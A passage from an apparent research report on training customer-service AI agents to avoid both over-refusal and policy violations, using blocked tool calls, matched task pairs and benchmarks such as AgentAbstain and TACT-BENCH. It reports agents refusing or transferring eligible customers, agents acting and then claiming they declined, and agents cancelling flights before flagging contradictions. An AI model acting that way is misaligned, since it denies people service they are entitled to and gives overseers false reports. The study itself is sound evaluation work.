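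Some of those recoveries probably took little skill. Of the 93 calls blocked in the airline trials, 42 were attempts to cancel ineligible reservations. If the right outcome was to leave the reservation alone, the block kept the database correct, and the agent only had to avoid making another mistake. The results don't show how often an agent completed an eligible request after a block.

In training, blocking would change the payoffs a great deal. Let g be the chance that the agent still handles an ineligible request correctly after a blocked call. Attempting is then worth qs + (1 − q)g, and it beats refusing when

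$$q > \frac{1-g}{1-g+s}$$

The threshold no longer includes the violation penalty. With g = 0.9 and s = 0.6, the agent should attempt any request with more than a 14% chance of being eligible. A rollout with a blocked call can also still succeed, and GRPO then has a successful example to reinforce instead of only a violation.

The new risk is that the agent relies entirely on the tools to enforce the policy. It could try every cancellation to see which ones go through, which would make it dangerous in any system without the same checks. A small deduction for each blocked call would discourage this, but a large one would bring back the original incentive to refuse.

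The checks also depend on the rules being correct. A language model can translate a policy document into formal rules, but it may leave out a condition or add one that isn't in the document, so somebody has to review the result. Even the researchers' own airline rules, which require the customer to have confirmed before the agent changes a reservation, allow that confirmation to come from anywhere earlier in the conversation and to be about a different reservation. Checks of this kind also can't verify some facts, such as whether a customer who claims to be ill is telling the truth.

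Blocking forbidden tool calls does not help with an agent that already refuses too much, because an agent that turns the customer away in its first reply never calls a tool. It still needs a reward for completing eligible requests or a penalty for refusing them. Blocking works well alongside either one, because where the tools stop violations, a developer can set a high penalty for missed service without causing forbidden cancellations.

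## Matched pairs of tasks for training and testing

Penalizing an agent for failing to serve eligible customers only helps if the agent can learn which customers are eligible. Ordinary training tasks teach this poorly, because eligible and ineligible requests usually differ in several ways and the agent may pick up on any of them. The two requests in a matched pair differ only in the detail that determines eligibility.

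### One ticket, one changed fact

In both halves of a pair, the same customer has a basic economy ticket and no insurance, and opens with the same message saying that their plans have changed and they want to cancel. The booking is 21 hours old in one half, so the agent should cancel it, and 45 hours old in the other, so the agent should refuse. The agent can tell the two cases apart only from the booking record.

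An agent that refuses every request passes only the ineligible half of each pair, so it averages 50%. An agent that cancels everything, and carries out each cancellation without error, also averages 50%. Both score 0% if a pair counts only when both halves are right. An agent that ignores the record and cancels at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks would pass no pairs.

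If an agent gets a share a of the eligible halves right and a share b of the ineligible ones, its paired score must lie in this range:

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; \text{paired score} \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

At 80% on each half, the paired score can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 64% if the mistakes fall independently.

The pairs should vary more than the booking time. An agent that saw only that fact change could learn to refuse everyone who booked more than 24 hours ago, including business-class passengers. Each ground for cancelling needs its own pairs, such as a 45-hour booking with and without insurance that covers the customer's illness. To test for reflexive escalation, a developer can pair the 21-hour booking with one in which the customer has already flown the outbound leg. The agent should cancel in the first case and transfer in the second. CaRT's interviews applied the same idea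 to deciding when to stop asking questions.

### Wording that gives the answer away

If only the ineligible customers mention a promised exception, an agent that refuses anyone who mentions one will pass every pair. To prevent this, the developer needs four versions of the task, with the 21-hour and 45-hour cases each written with and without the promise. The same agent then gets two of the four right and fails every pair in which both customers use the same words.

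*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn a cue of this kind. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually call for running code. Every factual question carried a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index. After training, the researchers added the tag to school mathematics problems. The model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without), so a grader that checked only the answers would have missed the extra searches.

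The researchers then varied how reliably a cue, an instruction about answer format, accompanied the factual questions. When the match was perfect, the cue raised the rate of needless searches on harder mathematics problems by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was 11.7 points at an 80% match, and there was none at 70%. Each setting had only one short training run on one model, so 70% can't be assumed to be a safe limit.

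Cues affected the model's use of a tool only when it had learned to use that tool well, and mainly when the cue's meaning suited the tool. Tags that resembled code had little effect when attached to the mathematics questions, on which the model barely improved in training. A transfer takes a single tool call, so a service agent will probably learn it early. Anger and disputed promises are also naturally associated with escalation, so both are plausible cues for a needless transfer.

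Yang and colleagues removed the habit by subtracting 0.5 for every tool call that a judge considered unnecessary. The cue then raised searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy held up. A developer could use the same deduction for needless transfers. Applying it to every tool would be risky, because their judge treats double-checking as unnecessary, and a service agent should be willing to check a record.

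### Separating risky wording from forbidden actions

*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses the four-version design to test tool-using agents on harmful requests rather than breaches of company policy. One family of tasks concerns a $50,000 invoice. In the version that sounds risky but is permitted, the user asks the agent to "inject a fabricated invoice" into a log that stays in an isolated test environment. In the version that sounds routine but is forbidden, the user asks for help with audit preparation that involves altering a real financial record. The other two versions are plainly worded, one permitted and one forbidden.

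The test covers 4,000 tasks, in 1,000 families of four versions each, and 17 combinations of models and agent software. GPT-5.5 handled 99.5% of the routine-sounding forbidden tasks safely but completed only 28.7% of the risky-sounding permitted ones. Lack of skill is unlikely to be the main reason, since its overall results imply that it handled about 78% of the other three versions correctly. Kimi K3 was equally safe on the forbidden tasks and completed 58.7% of the permitted ones, so GPT-5.5's greater caution did not make it safer on the forbidden tasks. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its safety training removed completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks but was safe on only 66.4% of the forbidden ones.

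These figures probably overstate how often an agent would refuse an ordinary customer. In another task family, the user asks to "penetrate" a school bulletin system to post an announcement, and few people would word the request that way. A customer-service version would need wording that real customers use, such as threats to complain or claims about what somebody said on the phone.

### How often agents get both halves right

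*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of matched pairs. It has 263 pairs of general office and personal tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. Only one thing differs between the two tasks, either the user's instruction, the state of the environment or the available tools.

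The reasons for holding back fall into eight categories. Five can be apparent before the agent uses a tool: a missing detail, an ambiguous action, contradictory constraints, unusually high stakes and a missing tool. The other three arise during the task, when a tool fails, sources conflict or a new risk appears. If the task involves changing something, the grader checks both the agent's actions and its final message, so the agent can't pass by making the change and then claiming it declined.

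Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task. The table gives the averages and three of the models.

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Most of these models act too readily, which is the opposite of blanket denial. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting. Its paired score matches Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but a developer worried about over-refusal would prefer Gemini. When Gemini correctly held back on one task in a pair, it also acted correctly on the other task 91% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude.

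The paired scores are close to what independent mistakes would produce. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that would be 59.2%, the product of its two success rates. A model's ability to do a task is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will notice when it shouldn't do it. In the three categories where the reason to hold back emerges during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information, so the main problem was not a failure to find the evidence.

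Paired scores were lowest for conflicting evidence (28%) and highest for missing tools (67%). In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user it had declined. In one pair, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

AgentAbstain gives the same credit for a flat refusal as for a clarifying question. A customer-service version should fail an agent that refuses the "family matter" customer without asking for more detail.

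### Crediting refusals only alongside service

*AgentAbstain* tests general assistants, whereas *TACT-BENCH* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests shop agents that have a written policy document and 33 tools. Its 2,852 tasks come from 17 scenarios. In 2,024 of the tasks, a persistent customer tries to get something the policy forbids, and in the other 828 the customer asks for something related that it allows. In one scenario, the forbidden request is to send a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval, and the permitted request is for a refund to a gift card already on the account. These are looser matches than the airline pair because the request itself changes.

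The score, called Paired Selective Trustworthiness, gives a refusal credit in proportion to the agent's success on the matching permitted tasks:

$$\text{PST} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} r_s\, c_s$$

Here S is the set of forbidden requests, r is 1 if the agent handled the request safely and explicitly refused it, and c is the share of the request's permitted counterparts that the agent completed. An agent that refuses every request has c = 0 throughout and scores 0. An agent also scores 0 on a forbidden request if it transfers the customer without explicitly refusing. In some tasks, the customer eventually gives up on the forbidden request and asks for a permitted alternative, and the agent fails if it refuses that too.

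Six models scored between 43% and 66% on the basic version of the test. Hashemi Rad and colleagues then added two safeguards that can block a tool call before it runs. One is a set of fixed checks written in code, and the other is a language model that reads the policy document and the conversation.

| PST | No safeguard | Checks in code | Language model as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 67.8% | 63.7% |
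| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.7% | 69.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.2% | 66.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.9% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 60.1% | 52.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% |

The language model safeguard increased refusals of forbidden requests by 8.8 points on average, slightly more than the 8.1 points for the checks in code. But it raised PST by only 2.0 points, compared with 8.6 for the checks in code, because agents using it completed fewer of the permitted tasks. A developer who tested only forbidden requests would have wrongly chosen the language model.

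In another part of the test, average PST was 15 points lower when the agent first completed an unrelated permitted task in the same conversation. Conversely, Sun and colleagues found that earlier refusals made models refuse more. A set of pairs should therefore include some in which the agent has already served or refused the customer.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) focuses on longer conversations. It ran 13 models through 35 workplace scenarios, producing more than 2,500 conversations averaging 14.7 turns. Each conversation gets one of five labels: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or indeterminate when a technical failure prevents a verdict. A correct refusal and an over-refusal can use identical words, so the label depends on whether the policy permitted the action at that moment.

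The researchers also gave the models "safe twins", which are closely matched requests that the policy permits.

| Model | Unsafe completions | Safe twins completed | Over-refusals on safe twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 95% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 74% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 98% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 85% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 70% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 62% | 32% |

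GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest unsafe completions and the fewest over-refusals, while Mistral Large 3 was worst on all three measures, so safety doesn't appear to require over-refusal here. Small differences between models deserve some caution, though. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and Llama's 98% and 9% add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same conversations with one label each.

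### Training on both kinds of mistake

Putting matched pairs into a training set doesn't by itself discourage blanket denial. Half the requests are ineligible, a higher share than in τ-bench's airline tasks. If the grader scores each half of a pair separately and the agent carries out 60% of eligible requests correctly, refusing every request scores 0.50 and attempting every request scores 0.30, even with no penalty for policy violations. The pairs make it easier to learn which fact decides eligibility, but the developer still needs to penalize failures to fulfill eligible requests or make the score for one half of a pair depend on the other.

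One such score would copy PST and multiply the reward for a correct refusal by the agent's success rate on the eligible half. Under standard GRPO this would change almost nothing, because the rewards for all rollouts of the ineligible task would be multiplied by the same number, which cancels when the trainer divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the push towards refusing would weaken as the success rate on the eligible half fell. No published run appears to have trained a service agent this way.

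Another approach is to correct individual decisions in both directions. In AgentBoundary, Yang and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train a separate 14-billion-parameter model to edit the short reasoning the agent writes before each action. The training examples come from task families outside the test. They teach the editor to leave safe and useful reasoning alone, to redirect reasoning that is about to lead to harm, and to change reasoning that wrongly treats permitted work as forbidden, so that the work resumes. For the 21-hour booking, the editor might replace "this fare can't be cancelled" with "this was booked within 24 hours, so I should confirm and cancel it".

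Across ten combinations of models and software, the editor raised completion of permitted tasks that sounded risky by 18.2 points on average, and safety on forbidden tasks that sounded routine by 5.4 points. The results for GPT-5.5 show how much of these gains came from training on both kinds of mistake.

| GPT-5.5 with | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| No editor | 28.7% | 99.5% |
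| An untrained editor | 46.7% | 87.6% |
| An earlier editor trained for safety | 32.6% | 99.7% |
| A program that blocks unsafe calls | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| The editor trained on both mistakes | 57.8% | 99.5% |

The untrained editor made GPT-5.5 more likely to act in general, including on forbidden tasks. The earlier safety editor raised completion by only 4 points, and the program that blocks calls lowered completion. The editor trained in both directions doubled completion without reducing safety on these forbidden tasks, but it lowered GPT-5.5's safety across all four versions from 99.4% to 95.5%. The experiment used written corrections instead of rewards, so it doesn't show how matched families would affect reinforcement learning.

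### Turning failed attempts into refusals

If a model never refuses, training has no refusals to reinforce. Guan and colleagues therefore create refusals from failed attempts at their number puzzles. When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, they keep the reasoning, replace the answer with an admission that the model couldn't solve the puzzle, and have the model summarise how far it got. They add this edited copy to the batch with a reward of 0, alongside the original, which gets −1.

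Adding refusals lets GRPO learn even when every attempt fails. If all eight rollouts are wrong, they normally have equal scores and no effect on training. With eight refusals added, each refusal gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. If six of the eight rollouts are right, only two refusals are added, and each gets −0.5. The model therefore learns to refuse puzzles it usually fails and to attempt those it usually solves.

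An 8-billion-parameter model's refusals rose from 14% to 37% on the puzzles it trained on, and its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. When it was trained with the same rewards but without the added refusals, it refused only 0.5%. On Sudoku, which wasn't in the training, refusals rose from 11% to 37% while accuracy stayed near 46%, so nearly all the new refusals replaced wrong answers. The 14-billion-parameter model did less well on Sudoku, where its refusals rose by 20 points and its correct answers fell by 6.

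Imitation alone worked much worse. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on a fixed collection of correct solutions and valid refusals, it solved 59% of the original kind of puzzle, but refused 95% of the Sudokus and solved none. A developer who tested only familiar tasks would not have seen this problem.

In customer service, turning every failure into a refusal example could teach blanket denial, because some of the requests the agent fails may be eligible. Suppose an agent attempts 50 matched pairs, fails 20 of the eligible requests, and wrongly acts on all 50 ineligible ones. Turning all 70 failures into refusals would make 20 of the new examples wrong. The developer should turn only the forbidden actions into refusals, and turn wrongly refused eligible requests into worked examples of completing them.

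### Cases that pairs leave out

Each task in a pair needs a clear right answer, so designers tend to remove doubtful cases. For AgentBoundary, reviewers checked whether the permitted and forbidden versions were so alike that someone could swap their labels. This makes the test fair, but an agent trained only on such tasks gets no practice with a customer whose "family matter" might or might not be an illness. A developer could add a third version in which the agent has to ask for details, and the customer then gives a covered reason, gives one that isn't covered, or stays vague.

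The simulated customer is another weakness, since both halves of a pair usually depend on the same user simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks.

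Polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39% of the simulator's messages and 20% of people's. The simulator also asked questions roughly twice as often as people did. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them.

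On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because an agent will tend to do better on another try at tasks chosen for five failures, even with the same simulator. Chance is a weaker explanation for the tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, where the agent succeeded with only 39% of the participants.

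The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Seshadri and colleagues didn't measure refusals separately, so the gap may have causes other than refusals. Still, an agent that refuses customers who write in a particular way could pass every pair in which a polite simulator plays both customers. Developers should write each pair in several styles, taken from real customers where possible, and use the same styles in both halves.

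Pairs can also miss a late exit if the grader checks only the agent's first decision. The agent might correctly tell the customer that the 21-hour booking is eligible, then transfer them when they ask how long the refund will take. *BLINDSPOT* shows how much a short test can miss, although it measured violations, not exits. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completions was 5% when conversations stopped after one turn, 17% after eight and 22% at full length. The grader should run both conversations to the end and check the final database. Some pairs should reveal the deciding fact only after several turns.

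### Rates to track during training

The mean reward can hide all three shortcuts, so a developer needs to measure several rates separately for eligible and ineligible requests. Matched pairs that the agent never trains on are the best test set for this.

| Rate | Warning sign on eligible requests | Warning sign on ineligible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Completion (for an ineligible request, a justified refusal or transfer) | Falls while the mean reward rises or stays flat | Rises only because the agent refuses everyone |
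| Violations | Changes to the wrong record, or without the customer's consent | Forbidden actions |
| Refusals | Rise, which suggests blanket denial | Fall, or stay high without a look-up |
| Transfers | Rise, which suggests reflexive escalation | Rise in cases the agent should refuse itself |
| Dialogue length | Falls along with completion, which suggests early ending | Falls because the agent stops opening the record |

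In an invented example, λ = 2 and the agent correctly executes 60% of the eligible requests it attempts. At step 100, it refuses 20% of eligible requests and 85% of ineligible ones, and attempts the rest. At step 200, it refuses 70% of eligible requests and 95% of ineligible ones. The agent now turns away most of the customers it should serve, and the gap between the two refusal rates has shrunk from 65 points to 25. Mean reward and violation counts don't reveal this problem. The mean reward is 0.515 at both steps and violations have fallen by two thirds, so the run looks stable and safer.

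That gap is worth plotting alongside the five rates. It approaches zero when an agent treats both halves alike, whether it refuses everyone or nobody. Similar gaps for transfers and abandoned conversations would show whether the agent has merely switched from one way of avoiding the task to another.

The set of pairs should be fairly large. With 263 pairs, the uncertainty range for the difference between the two best models on *AgentAbstain* was −7.2 to +5.5 points, so a change of a few points between two checkpoints may be noise. Running each half several times helps average out the randomness of single conversations, but covering more of the policy document requires more pairs.
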